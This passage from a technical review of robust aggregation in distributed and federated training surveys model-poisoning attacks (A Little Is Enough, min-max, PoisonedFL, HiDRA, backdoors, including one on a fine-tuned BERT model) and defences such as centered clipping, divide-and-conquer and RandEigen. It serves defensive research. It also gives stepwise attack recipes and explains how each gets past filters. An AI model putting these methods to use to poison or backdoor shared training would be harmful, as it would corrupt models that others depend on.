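When workers all have similar data, c falls as more of them join, possibly because part of their shared movement corrects old noise. Averaging leaves some of the workers' noise in the shared model, though less when there are more workers, and in the next round they all move in the same direction to correct it. In an idealized case, there is no further progress to make, the server takes a plain average, and each round is long enough that where workers end up doesn't depend on where they started. With M workers, c is then 1/(M + 1), which is 0.33 for two workers and 0.06 for 16. These values are close to the measured ones, so some of the measured agreement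 may not be new progress.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, found even less agreement. Their version of DiLoCo synchronizes a few layers at a time, and most of their runs had two workers. The similarity started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. It was lower for larger models. It was much higher in the first transformer layer than in later ones, so a single r for the whole model hides large differences between layers.

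| Study | Parameters | H | Workers | Data | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | mostly 150 million in the paper | 250, 500, 1,000 | 8 | same and different | higher with larger H and with the same data |
| Khaled and colleagues, 2025 | 150 million | 50 or 500 in the main runs | 2 to 16 | same | 0.3 falling to 0.1 as workers join |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 35 million to 4 billion | 30 or 100 in the main runs | 2 | web text | 0.1, then 0, then −0.1 during training |

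The two 2025 papers disagree about runs with two workers, and neither states H for its similarity measurements. Shorter rounds, larger models and layer-by-layer synchronization could all have lowered the similarity values in *Streaming DiLoCo*.

Training still worked well there. With 30 local steps, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for data-parallel training. In another test, one worker's model had a loss of 2.77, while the average of the two workers' models had 2.68. Averaging can therefore improve a model by cancelling noise, even when the updates have almost no direction in common.

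### Converting similarity into r

Suppose each honest update is the sum of a shared part and a deviation. The shared part is the same for all workers, and the deviations have equal lengths and are at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The inner product of two updates is then the squared length of the shared part. So c is the shared fraction of an update's squared length, the deviation makes up the remaining 1 − c, and

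r² = (1 − c)/c

The signal here, as in the growth law, is the shared part of the updates, without the noise left in the observed average m. Averaging M updates divides the squared length of the noise by M. The last two columns of the table apply this to eight honest workers.

| c | r | Shared fraction of the average's squared length | r calculated from the observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 89% | 0.9 |
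| 0.1 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 0.04 | 4.9 | 25% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 7% | 2.5 |

The measurements of Khaled and colleagues correspond to an r of about 1.5 with two workers and 3 with 16. For most of the training in *Streaming DiLoCo*, c was too close to zero to give a useful estimate of r. If "about 0" means between 0 and 0.05, r could be any number above 4.4.

The formula works only when c is positive. When c is zero, there is no shared part and r is infinite. A negative c would require the shared part to have a negative squared length, which is impossible, so the deviations can't be unrelated, as the formula assumes they are.

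Differences in data could explain this. If two workers split a dataset between them, the peculiarities of the two halves pull in exactly opposite directions from the workers' joint average. Late in training, when the shared gradient is small, these opposing pulls can outweigh it. The observed updates still cancel only partly, since two updates of equal length with c = −0.1 have an average about 67 percent as long as either of them.

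A server can track c without comparing every pair of updates. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, do something similar to decide how often workers should synchronize. They calculate the *coherence* of N updates:

C = N × |average update|² / mean squared length of the updates

For updates of equal length, C equals 1 + (N − 1)c. C is N if all the updates are identical, 1 if they are at right angles to one another, and less than 1 if they cancel more than unrelated updates would.

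The *AutoLoCo* controller shortens rounds when coherence falls too far below its earlier level or the workers move too far from the shared model. In a test with four workers, it used rounds of 750 steps for part of training, compared with 500 in the standard run. This suggests agreement did not drop sharply over the extra 250 steps.

### The limit set by few workers

Consider a min-max attack along the reversed average, in which every malicious worker sends −λm. If M honest updates have length L and are at right angles to each other:

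1. Their average m has length L/√M.
2. Any two of them are √2 × L apart.
3. The squared distance from −λm to each honest update is L² + (λ² + 2λ)L²/M.
4. Min-max allows this to be at most 2L², so λ² + 2λ can be at most M.

The largest multiplier is therefore

λ = √(M + 1) − 1

A positive c lowers the limit on λ because it makes the honest average longer and brings the honest updates closer together. With eight honest workers, the limit is 2 when c = 0 and about 1.2 when c = 0.1.

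With λ = 2, cancelling eight honest updates takes four malicious workers, a third of the twelve in total. If c is 0.1, it takes seven malicious workers.

| Honest workers | Largest λ | Malicious share needed to cancel the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% |
| 24 | 4 | 20% |
| 99 | 9 | 10% |

An attacker therefore needs a smaller share of the workers to stall a larger run in this way. Adding honest workers averages away more of the noise and shortens m, but individual updates remain just as far apart, so the attacker's allowance hardly changes.

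In a run with eight workers, a malicious minority can reverse the average only if c is negative. At c = 0, one attacker leaves 65 percent of the honest average, two leave 34 percent and three leave 8 percent. These results assume that the server enforces the distance limit and then averages the updates that pass.

The same limit applies to Zheng and colleagues' test with five local epochs. Their server drew about eight honest workers per round, and the highest multiplier they observed on Purchase-100 was 2, the maximum for eight updates at right angles. The r of about 2.6 calculated from that multiplier is therefore close to the largest value measurable with eight such workers, and the true r may have been much higher. The attack may have failed because so few workers took part in each round, regardless of the number of local steps.

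When c is small, the average that the attacker reverses is mostly noise, so most of the attacker's shift cancels noise. At c = 0.01, for example, noise makes up 93 percent of the squared length of an eight-worker average. An attacker who knew the shared direction could push against that direction alone. In the idealized model, this would let one attacker among eight workers reverse the shared progress if c were below about 0.018, even after averaging diluted its update.

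But finding the shared direction would take a lot of compute. At c = 0.01, noise still makes up half the squared length of an average of 99 honest updates. To get an estimate that good, the attacker would have to train 99 copies of the model for a full round, unless the shared direction changes slowly enough to learn from earlier rounds. Pushing along this estimate would cancel about 94 percent of the shared progress.

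### Inner optimizers and merging methods

An attacker can exploit the directions of the spread as well as its length. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) measured these directions in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*. They took checkpoints of a model with 178 million parameters and trained 64 copies from the same starting point on different data. They compared AdamW, Muon, SOAP and SPlus. The last two rotate each weight matrix's coordinates to separate correlated noise before rescaling it.

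Their measure of unevenness is 0 if the noise is equally strong in every direction. They also compared the curvature of the loss along the noisiest direction with its curvature along random directions.

| Inner optimizer | Unevenness after 1 step | After 30 steps | Relative curvature along the noisiest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 35 | 11 | 460–730 |
| Muon | 3.8 | 3.3 | 47–100 |
| SOAP | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.2–5.2 |
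| SPlus | 0.43 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Noise with unevenness a is equivalent to equal noise in a fraction 1/(1 + a²) of all directions. For AdamW after 30 steps, that fraction is 1/122, which would leave about 820,000 directions in a model with 100 million parameters. Unrelated deviations spread over that many directions are almost exactly at right angles to each other. This supports the right-angle assumption in the idealized calculations, at least for workers with similar data.

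The curvature results are less reassuring because, with AdamW, honest updates vary most in directions where the loss is very sensitive. A malicious shift along those directions could look like ordinary noise while doing far more damage than a random shift of the same length. Muon reduces this problem, and SOAP and SPlus reduce it further. Belilovsky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Muon kept the workers' updates more consistent in direction as the number of workers grew.

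Their results also suggest that rare synchronization is not the main source of disagreement. All the runs used the same total batch size, so each of 64 workers had a small share. With AdamW, the final loss was 2.880 for data-parallel training, 3.157 when workers synchronized after every step (H = 1), and 3.208 when they synchronized every 30 steps. Most of the gap was therefore present at H = 1, where each worker already applied AdamW to its own small, noisy batch. The comparison isn't exact, because only the 30-step runs used outer momentum.

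*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports that longer rounds still raised DiLoCo's loss, from 2.950 at H = 30 to 3.008 at H = 240, in tests with eight workers and 178 million parameters. This is compatible with the finding that c rises with H, because cosine similarity compares the workers only with each other. They can agree more while their average becomes a worse substitute for frequent synchronization.

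The same paper tested whether methods for merging separately trained models could replace the plain average. The best one equalizes the strength of all directions in each weight matrix of the averaged update. With outer momentum, it lowered the loss from 2.950 to 2.889 at H = 30. Weakening only the strongest directions gave 2.894, while strengthening only the weakest gave 2.931. So most of the benefit came from limiting a few dominant directions. The method might also limit a malicious shift concentrated in those directions, but it could amplify one in weak directions.

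Another merging method, TIES, removes small values and then averages only those whose sign matches the weighted majority for that parameter. Without outer momentum, its loss was 2.997, compared with 2.990 for the plain average. Discarding values that disagreed with the majority did little harm to honest training, at least in this test. But in the image tests described earlier, robust rules lost much more accuracy when workers had very uneven data.

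### Predictions for each attack

All these measurements come from runs with honest workers. None of the six studies reports a test of A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, min-max or min-sum on DiLoCo, so the effects below are predictions from the idealized model.

The table converts the earlier thresholds for inner-product manipulation into cosine similarities. In a run with eight workers, the attack can reverse the combined update if c is below the value shown.

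| Malicious workers | Median | Krum, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.41 | not allowed |

Krum looks vulnerable, even to a single attacker, at every similarity reported in the two 2025 papers. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum would require c above about 0.95.

The median does better. At c = 0.1, one attacker could slow training, but reversing it would take two. If c is nearly zero, as in *Streaming DiLoCo*, one attacker might be enough to reverse it. These thresholds assume the attacker knows which way the shared progress moves each parameter. When the observed average is mostly noise, the attacker will often guess wrong and do less damage.

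A Little Is Enough does not depend on the shared direction. Against Krum, a lone attacker among eight workers can shift its update by about 1.15 spreads, which at c = 0.1 is 3.2 times the length of the shared progress. But Krum selects one update instead of averaging them, and an honest update would also deviate by three times the length of the shared progress. In a single round, the attack may therefore do little more harm than Krum does on its own. However, the attacker can choose the direction of the shift and repeat it across rounds, while honest noise keeps changing.

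Min-max and min-sum have about the same allowance as this attack on Krum. The small number of workers limits them when they push against the observed average and the server averages the updates that pass its filter. It does not limit them when they push sideways, and the damage then also depends on how sensitive the loss is in the chosen direction.

Backdoor attacks may benefit most from low similarity between honest updates. When c is close to zero, the spread is nearly as long as a whole honest update. Suppose a malicious worker spends the whole round training for its backdoor, and its update has normal length and is at right angles to all the honest ones. At c = 0.1, that update would be only about 5 percent further from each honest update than they are from each other, and at c = 0.01, only 0.5 percent. A distance filter would probably miss it unless the distances between honest updates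 were extremely uniform, and the attacker could close the gap by mixing some ordinary training into the round.

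## Small shifts repeated over few or many rounds

A malicious shift no larger than the spread of honest updates can ruin training because the attacker can repeat it. Noise points in a new direction every round, so over R rounds it adds up to only √R spreads. A shift of a tenth of a spread in the same direction every round adds up to R/10 spreads. After 6,250 rounds, the noise comes to about 79 spreads and the shift to 625.

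In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues measured how steady such shifts are. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 6,250 rounds and attacked it with A Little Is Enough. Shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94. This makes sense because the attack moves every parameter in proportion to the honest standard deviation, which changes slowly. They then reversed the shift in every second round. Each shift was still computed the same way, but training under the trimmed mean converged normally, so almost all the damage had come from shifts accumulating over rounds.

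### The limit for rules without memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a server cannot eliminate this error if it ignores which worker sent which update. The theorem covers any method whose result is unaffected by shuffling the workers' names in every round, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such method, there is a bowl-shaped loss that stays above its minimum by at least a constant times δσ²/λ, even after many rounds. Here δ is the fraction of workers that are malicious, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and λ is the curvature of the loss.

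The proof constructs two problems with a single parameter x that look the same to the server:

1. In problem A, all workers are honest. A worker's gradient is usually λx, but with a small probability p it is λx − σ/√p. The average gradient is λx − σ√p, so the minimum is at x = σ√p/λ.
2. In problem B, honest workers always send λx, and the minimum is at x = 0. The malicious workers imitate the rare gradients of problem A, as often as chance would have produced them there.
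3. With p = δ/6, there is at least an even chance that the malicious workers are numerous enough to do this in every round. The server then receives the same numbers in both problems, in a different order.
4. It has to give the same answer to both, so it is wrong about at least one.

If 12 percent of workers are malicious and σ and λ both equal 1, then p is 0.02. The rare gradients then differ from the usual ones by about 7.1, and the two minima are 0.14 apart.

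Knowing which worker sent each gradient would expose the attacker, because the rare gradients come from different workers over time in problem A but always from the same few in problem B. This only helps if the malicious workers keep their identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different workers can be malicious in each round, the limit also applies to methods with memory, and they suggest registering participants in advance. Registration is harder in an open run. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) warns that malicious participants can disconnect and return with a new strategy.

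The theorem does not directly cover small DiLoCo runs, because its proof needs about 24 malicious workers for a run of 128 rounds. But the same construction works for one malicious worker among eight if p, the probability of a rare gradient, is lower. In an idealized calculation, p can be as high as about 1.2 percent for 128 rounds and 0.05 percent for 64,000. The limit falls because a lone attacker cannot imitate two rare gradients in the same round, and a longer run is more likely to include such a round. For a given amount of noise per update, the attack is therefore easier against a small group that trains for few rounds.

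Long rounds also reduce that noise. Allouah and colleagues note that the lower bound extends easily to local steps by replacing σ² with σ²/H. For memoryless rules, it then matches their upper bound up to constants.

### Worker momentum and centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each worker send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If g is the new gradient and u the worker's running average, the worker replaces u with

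(1 − β)g + βu

and sends the result. This is called worker momentum. With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last 10 gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. If the noise is independent from step to step, the spread shrinks by a factor of about 4.4 in the first case and 14 in the second. A steady malicious shift does not shrink, so it becomes easier to spot.

The server combines these averages by *centered clipping*. It starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and limits the length of each worker's difference from v to a radius τ. It then adds the average of these clipped differences to v. A single malicious worker among n can therefore contribute at most τ/n to the step away from v, and the server doesn't have to discard any worker's average.

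Keeping every update matters because the median of skewed honest updates differs from their average even without an attacker, and this error can recur in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. With one image per worker per step, median-like rules reached only 75 percent accuracy, about what a model gets if it learns just the two most common classes. In DiLoCo, each update sums hundreds of local steps, which should make the noise more symmetrical and reduce this error.

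With worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient falls towards zero roughly as √(σ²(δ + 1/n)/R) over R rounds, so no lasting error remains. The proof assumes that all workers draw on the same data. For centered clipping, it also assumes that at most 10 percent of workers are malicious, so it does not cover even one attacker among eight.

Özfatura and colleagues tested momentum against the A Little Is Enough attack with five of 25 workers malicious. Raising the momentum coefficient β from 0 to 0.99 increased CIFAR-10 accuracy by 33 points under the trimmed mean and by 48 points under centered clipping with a radius of 1.

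### An attack redesigned for clipping

A weakness of centered clipping is that the attacker can work out its reference point, the previous combined update. The server shares the new model after every round, so a worker that knows the learning rate can calculate that update. A DiLoCo worker could do the same if it knew the outer optimizer's settings.

A Little Is Enough places its update near the current honest average, which may be far from the reference point. If it is, clipping shortens the malicious shift along with the rest of the update's difference from that point. Özfatura and colleagues instead start from the reference point and add a shift at right angles to a mixture that is mostly the previous combined update. If the shift's length is at most τ, clipping leaves it unchanged. Momentum helps the attacker here because it makes the combined update change slowly, so the direction of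 the shift also changes slowly.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.99 and five of 25 workers malicious.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 82.9 | 65.9 |
| Geometric median | 72.3 | 52.6 |
| Centered clipping, radius 1 | 84.6 | 48.9 |

The rule that did best against the old attack did worst against the new one. Filtering updates by how closely their direction matched the reference point would not have helped, because at this radius and momentum the honest average had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with it, while the malicious update had 0.27.

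The attack's effect also depends on how many workers are malicious. With one malicious worker out of 25, accuracy under clipping was 60.4 percent without momentum and 85.1 percent with momentum (β = 0.99). With three, accuracy fell to 65.9 percent even with momentum, and to 37.0 percent when the workers' data differed.

Özfatura and colleagues propose hiding the reference point. Their server sorts workers into small groups, clips one group's average at a time and moves the reference after each group. This restored most of the lost accuracy in their tests. But eight workers in groups of three would form only three groups, so the attacker would have much less to guess.

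### Keeping one direction for the whole run

Xie, Fang and Gong built their own attack, PoisonedFL, around repetition. It works without any training data or knowledge of honest updates:

1. Before training, the attacker picks a random sign for every parameter and keeps these signs for the whole run.
2. In each round, all malicious workers send an update with those signs. The attacker estimates how much honest workers change each parameter from the last movement of the shared model, and copies those proportions.
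3. It makes the whole update a multiple of that last movement, at first eight times as long.
4. It checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds by more than chance would explain. If not, a filter has probably removed the updates, so the attacker shortens them by 30 percent.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the final model misclassified when about 17 percent of workers were malicious. An error of 90 percent is no better than guessing.

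| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 34.6 | 44.8 | 90.0 |
| Median | 34.5 | 34.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 90.0 |

Xie, Fang and Gong attribute the gap to earlier attacks cancelling themselves out. They tracked two of these attacks on MNIST and found that, for most of the run, more than a third of the parameters in the malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next. One attack did serious damage in the first 1,000 rounds, when only about 10 percent of signs changed, but the model recovered as sign changes became more frequent.

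They did not track A Little Is Enough, and Özfatura and colleagues' measurements suggest that self-cancellation isn't why it failed here. Its shifts, 0.74 standard deviations with few malicious workers, were probably too small. PoisonedFL sends much longer updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a constant direction. When the attacker made its updates enormous, the attack worked about as well under the median and the trimmed mean, which fits the earlier calculation that hiding gains nothing in a single round against these rules. Multi-Krum rejected the enormous updates, so the attacker had to adjust their length to get past it.

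A server that remembers past updates could look for workers whose updates keep the same signs every round. Xie, Fang and Gong tested such a detector and found that it caught the malicious workers easily. But once the attacker flipped more than about 8 percent of the signs at random each round, the detector missed every malicious worker, and the attack still wrecked the model. Mouri and colleagues still included PoisonedFL among their comparison attacks in 2026.

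The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 10,000 rounds, compared with 128 in the main DiLoCo experiment. PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing, both when workers trained for one local epoch per round and when they trained for ten, but the number of rounds stayed the same. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when longer rounds leave the attacker fewer chances to repeat its shift.

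### Total shift over a fixed number of local steps

A simple calculation can fill this gap. Suppose each worker takes T local steps in the whole run, so there are T/H rounds. The calculation assumes that:

- workers use plain SGD with a fixed learning rate η, and the gradient is constant, as in the growth laws for the spread;
- in every round, the hidden shift is the same fraction a of the spread and points the same way;
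- honest training does not undo the shift, and the server applies the combined update without outer momentum, which would enlarge every total by about the same factor.

If the spread is all noise, the shift in one round is aησ√H. Multiplying by T/H rounds gives a total of

aησT/√H

If the spread is all heterogeneity, the shift in one round is aηζH, and the total is aηζT, which does not depend on H.

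With noise alone, going from H = 1 to H = 500 lets the attacker push about 22 times as far per round, but in 500 times fewer rounds, so the total shift is about 22 times smaller. The next table uses the earlier example, with noise of 10 and heterogeneity of 0.5 per step, for a run of 64,000 local steps with a = η = 1.

| H | Rounds | Shift per round, noise only | Total, noise only | Total, heterogeneity only | Total, both |
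|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 10 | 640,000 | 32,000 | 641,000 |
| 30 | 2,133 | 55 | 117,000 | 32,000 | 121,000 |
| 500 | 128 | 224 | 28,600 | 32,000 | 42,900 |

Honest progress adds up to 64,000 in every row. Dividing the total shift by that progress gives a times r, so under these assumptions the spread-to-signal ratio measures both the damage in one round and the accumulated damage.

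The result changes if the attacker takes part in a fixed number of rounds instead of the whole run. An attacker who joins for the last three rounds to plant a backdoor can shift the model 22 times as far in total at H = 500 as at H = 1. The honest workers also have no later rounds to correct the shift.

### When honest training pushes back

Honest training does undo shifts where the loss is curved. Suppose, as before, that each local step removes 1 percent of the remaining distance to the minimum. The shared model then settles where the honest workers undo as much in each round as the attacker adds. If the attacker adds D per round, the lasting displacement is

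D / (1 − 0.99^H)

The maximum size of D depends on the filter. For a shift of one spread, the table gives the lasting displacement from noise alone, as a multiple of the noise in one local step.

| H | Filter limits each parameter | Filter limits only total length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 18 | 21 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 |
| 500 | 7 | 22 |

When the filter limits each parameter separately, as the median and the trimmed mean do, the attacker can use only the noise in the curved direction, which the slope also limits. A filter that checks only the total length is easier to exploit. If most of the noise lies in flat directions, where it keeps growing, the attacker can put that whole length into a curved direction. Lengthening rounds beyond about 100 steps then starts to help the attacker again, though the displacement at H = 500 is still less than a quarter of its value at H = 1.

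Heterogeneity again behaves differently. During a long round, each worker drifts towards the minimum of the loss on its own data and stops there. With a filter that limits each parameter, the longer drift and the smaller number of rounds cancel exactly, so the lasting displacement is aζ/λ for every H.

### Averaging within rounds or across them

Worker momentum and long rounds both protect against hidden shifts by averaging out noise. Summing 500 local steps reduces the noise relative to the signal as much as worker momentum with β of about 0.996. But momentum requires workers to communicate at every step. This keeps them from drifting apart, but DiLoCo is designed to avoid such frequent communication.

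The server applies DiLoCo's outer momentum after combining the updates, when a hidden shift is already in the result, so it can't substitute for worker momentum. Özfatura and colleagues cite earlier work that found momentum protects better at the workers than at the server. AdamW's running average of gradients does act at the worker, but it normally covers only about ten steps, and the accumulated update already sums hundreds.

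DiLoCo workers could also average their accumulated updates across rounds. Allouah and colleagues consider this impractical in federated learning, where a phone may take part in only a few rounds. DiLoCo workers take part in every round, but a run may not have many rounds. With H = 500 local steps per round, β = 0.9 would average over about 5,000 local steps, during which the model may have changed a lot. With β = 0.99, the average would cover most of a 128-round run.

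Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study a similar trade-off. They fix the total number of gradients that honest workers compute and ask how many each worker should average before sending an update. Larger batches mean fewer, less noisy updates. Their upper bound on the error under worker momentum has three kinds of terms:

- The main terms do not depend on the batch size B.
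- One term falls as 1/√B, and it exists only if there are malicious workers.
- One term grows in proportion to B, because the model gets fewer updates.

The best batch size therefore rises with the malicious fraction. By Yang and colleagues' formula, it is 1.6 to 2.3 times as large with three malicious workers out of eight as with one, depending on the robust rule. They also found that very large batches reduced accuracy even without an attack. Having few rounds probably harms DiLoCo less than large-batch training, because DiLoCo's workers keep updating their models between synchronizations, whereas a large batch produces only one step.

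A server that tracks workers across rounds also has less to compare when there are few rounds. Suppose that, over the whole run, it adds up each worker's deviations from the average and looks for unusually large sums. If honest deviations are pure noise, an honest worker's sum grows to √R spreads after R rounds, while a steady shift of *a* spreads per round grows to *a*R.

| H | Rounds | Honest sum, in spreads | Sum of a steady shift of 0.1 spreads | Smallest shift that stands out |
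|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 253 | 6,400 | 0.004 spreads |
| 500 | 128 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 0.09 spreads |

The last column gives 1/√R, the shift whose sum equals the honest sum. The server would catch a shift of a tenth of a spread long before the end of the run at H = 1, but could barely tell it from noise after all 128 rounds at H = 500.

If the attacker stays just below this threshold, the total shift per malicious worker is ησ√T, whatever H is. Long rounds therefore reduce the total shift by a factor of √H when the server has no memory, but not when it retains all past updates. To this extent, worker momentum and long rounds are alternative ways of using the same information. The main terms in Yang and colleagues' bound are consistent with this because they also depend on the total amount of computation, not on how workers divide it into updates.

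This applies only when honest updates differ because of noise. An honest worker with unusual data deviates in the same direction every round, so the sum of its deviations also grows in proportion to R. If a malicious worker's steady shift is no larger than that deviation, the length of its sum will not reveal it, however many rounds the server compares.

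## Filters that look at direction instead of distance

A server needs many rounds to compare a worker's updates over time. But if several malicious workers shift their updates in the same direction, the server can look for that shift within a single round.

The server measures variance along a direction by projecting every update onto that direction, which gives one number per worker, and taking the variance of those numbers. In a model with millions of parameters, honest updates can lie far from their average and still vary little along any one direction. Suppose eight honest updates lie at distance s from their average and equally far from each other. Their total variance of s² is divided evenly among seven directions, so the variance along each is s²/7, or about 0.14s².

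Now add two malicious workers that both send the same vector, also at distance s but at right angles to all the honest deviations. Their distance looks ordinary. Across the ten workers, however, the variance is:

- 0.8 × s²/7, or about 0.11s², along each honest direction;
- 0.2 × 0.8 × s², or 0.16s², along the malicious direction.

The updates now vary most along the direction of the malicious shift. The two malicious updates lie 0.8s from the overall average in that direction and the honest ones only 0.2s, so the server can identify which to remove.

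Most attacks produce such a shared direction because, as Mouri and colleagues note, colluding workers send identical or nearly identical updates. Adding a little noise to each copy wouldn't hide what they have in common. If the attackers pushed in unrelated directions, ten shifts would add up to only about 3.2 times the length of one.

With n workers, f malicious and h honest, the malicious direction becomes the largest when the shift exceeds s√(n/(f(h − 1))). The table compares this threshold with the longest shift that min-max allows. Both are measured in spreads under the same idealized assumptions.

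| Workers | Malicious | Min-max limit | Shift that becomes the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.01 | 0.25 |

### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr built a filter on this idea and published it together with their attacks. They call it divide-and-conquer. In each round, the server:

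1. picks a random set of parameters (10,000 in the main tests), because they considered the calculation too expensive for a whole model;
2. subtracts the average update;
3. finds the direction along which the updates vary most;
4. scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction;
5. discards the updates with the highest scores, usually as many as the number of malicious workers it expects;
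6. averages the rest.

The server can repeat the first five steps with new random sets and keep only the updates that survive every time. The main tests used a single pass.

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging attack on each defence. The attackers made up 20 percent of the workers and saw all honest gradients. VGG11 is a deeper image network than AlexNet.

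| Task | Best earlier rule | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The most damaging attack on divide-and-conquer was one that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed specifically against it. With AlexNet, the min-max attack lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, and A Little Is Enough lowered it by 3.0.

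The best earlier rule on Purchase and MNIST also used direction, discarding updates whose cosine similarity to a weighted average was unusual. But it lost 47 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, probably because an update shifted sideways by the spread of the honest updates is still about as similar to their average as a typical honest update is. Divide-and-conquer finds the suspicious direction from the updates themselves instead of using a fixed reference direction.

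The paper also gives a condition under which the filter can separate honest from malicious updates. If the variance along every direction is at most σ² and a fraction ε of the updates is malicious, the squared distance between the honest and malicious averages must be at least 6σ²/ε. With 40 honest and ten malicious workers, as on CIFAR-10, the required distance is 0.88 spreads in the idealized case. A full min-max shift of 1.03 spreads exceeds it, which fits the small loss in the test. An attacker who stayed below 0.36 spreads would get past the filter, but averaging with the 30 remaining honest updates would reduce the shift to about 0.09 spreads.

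The filter did much worse on FEMNIST, where the handwriting differs between workers. When the attacker knew the honest gradients, the min-sum attack reduced accuracy from 86.6 percent without an attack to 7.3 percent. When the attacker didn't know them, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points, and divide-and-conquer still did better than the earlier rules.

These filters can discard honest updates when data are uneven, because honest workers then have shared directions of their own. If the eight honest workers in the earlier example formed two equal groups pulling in opposite directions, the variance between the groups would be 0.8s², five times the variance along the malicious direction. The server would discard two honest updates and keep both malicious ones.

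Each pass examines only one direction, which attackers can also exploit. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) points out that divide-and-conquer does not limit the damage from attackers who adapt to this, since some of them can shift their updates along other directions.

### An error limit based on one direction

A more thorough filter keeps filtering until no direction has suspiciously high variance. This guarantees that the gap between the rule's output and the honest average is at most β√V, where V is the largest variance of the honest updates along any single direction. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) calls rules with this guarantee *strong* robust aggregators. For the best rules, β is roughly proportional to the square root of the malicious fraction and does not depend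 on the number of parameters.

The bounds given earlier for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum use the spread s, which combines the variance along all directions. If honest updates vary equally along each of d directions, s is √d times √V, the standard deviation along any one direction. For a model with 150 million parameters, √d is about 12,000. Choudhary and colleagues therefore call the median and the trimmed mean *weak* aggregators.

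The standard strong method works like this:

1. The server finds the direction of greatest variance.
2. If that variance is below a threshold, the server averages the remaining updates and stops. The threshold is usually between 4.5 and 9 times the honest variance V, which the server must know.
3. Otherwise, it removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the average along that direction. It always removes the furthest one.
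4. It then recalculates the direction and repeats.

This works because attackers cannot move the average without adding variance. If a small fraction ε of the workers all shift their updates by D, the average moves by εD and the variance along that direction rises by about εD². Moving the average by δ therefore adds about δ²/ε to the variance, so limiting the variance in every direction also limits how far attackers can move the average.

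Finding the direction of greatest variance takes more computing resources as the number of parameters grows, so practical versions split each update into chunks of about 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed HiDRA, an attack that places a shift just below the threshold in every chunk. If the error is the same in every chunk, the total error is the error in one chunk multiplied by the square root of the number of chunks. A model of 134 million parameters has about 134,000 chunks, so the total error is about 366 times the error in one. In several of their tests with 20 percent of workers malicious, HiDRA reduced accuracy from over 80 percent to below 10 percent, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than five points.

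### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues developed RandEigen to make strong filtering practical for large models without chunks. It differs from the standard method in two ways.

RandEigen uses a random projection to compress each update into a much shorter list of random combinations of its parameters. With the paper's settings, this reduces 134 million parameters to about 1,900 numbers and changes the distances between updates by no more than about 10 percent. The server looks for the direction of greatest variance among the compressed updates, but it filters and averages the full updates.

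RandEigen also doesn't need the honest variance as an input. It stops when the largest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, when too few updates remain, or when it reaches a set number of passes. This removes the fixed threshold that HiDRA exploits.

In a language test, 20 workers, four of them malicious, fine-tuned BERT, a model of about 134 million parameters, to recognize whether film reviews were positive. Under the HiDRA attack, accuracy was 92.7 percent with RandEigen, compared with 43.7 and 47.1 percent with two chunked filters. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor from 100 percent to 6.6 percent. Without an attack, accuracy was about two points lower with RandEigen than with a plain average.

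These results are better evidence for RandEigen than its proven guarantee is. The theorem gives β = √20 × (2/ε + 2), where ε is the malicious fraction, and covers fractions up to 1/12. At 1/12, β is about 116, and it grows as ε shrinks, so the guarantee is weaker when there are fewer attackers. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is about 0.8 spreads. Even if the honest variance is divided evenly among all available directions, RandEigen's bound is tighter than the trimmed mean's only when there are more than about 20,000 honest workers.

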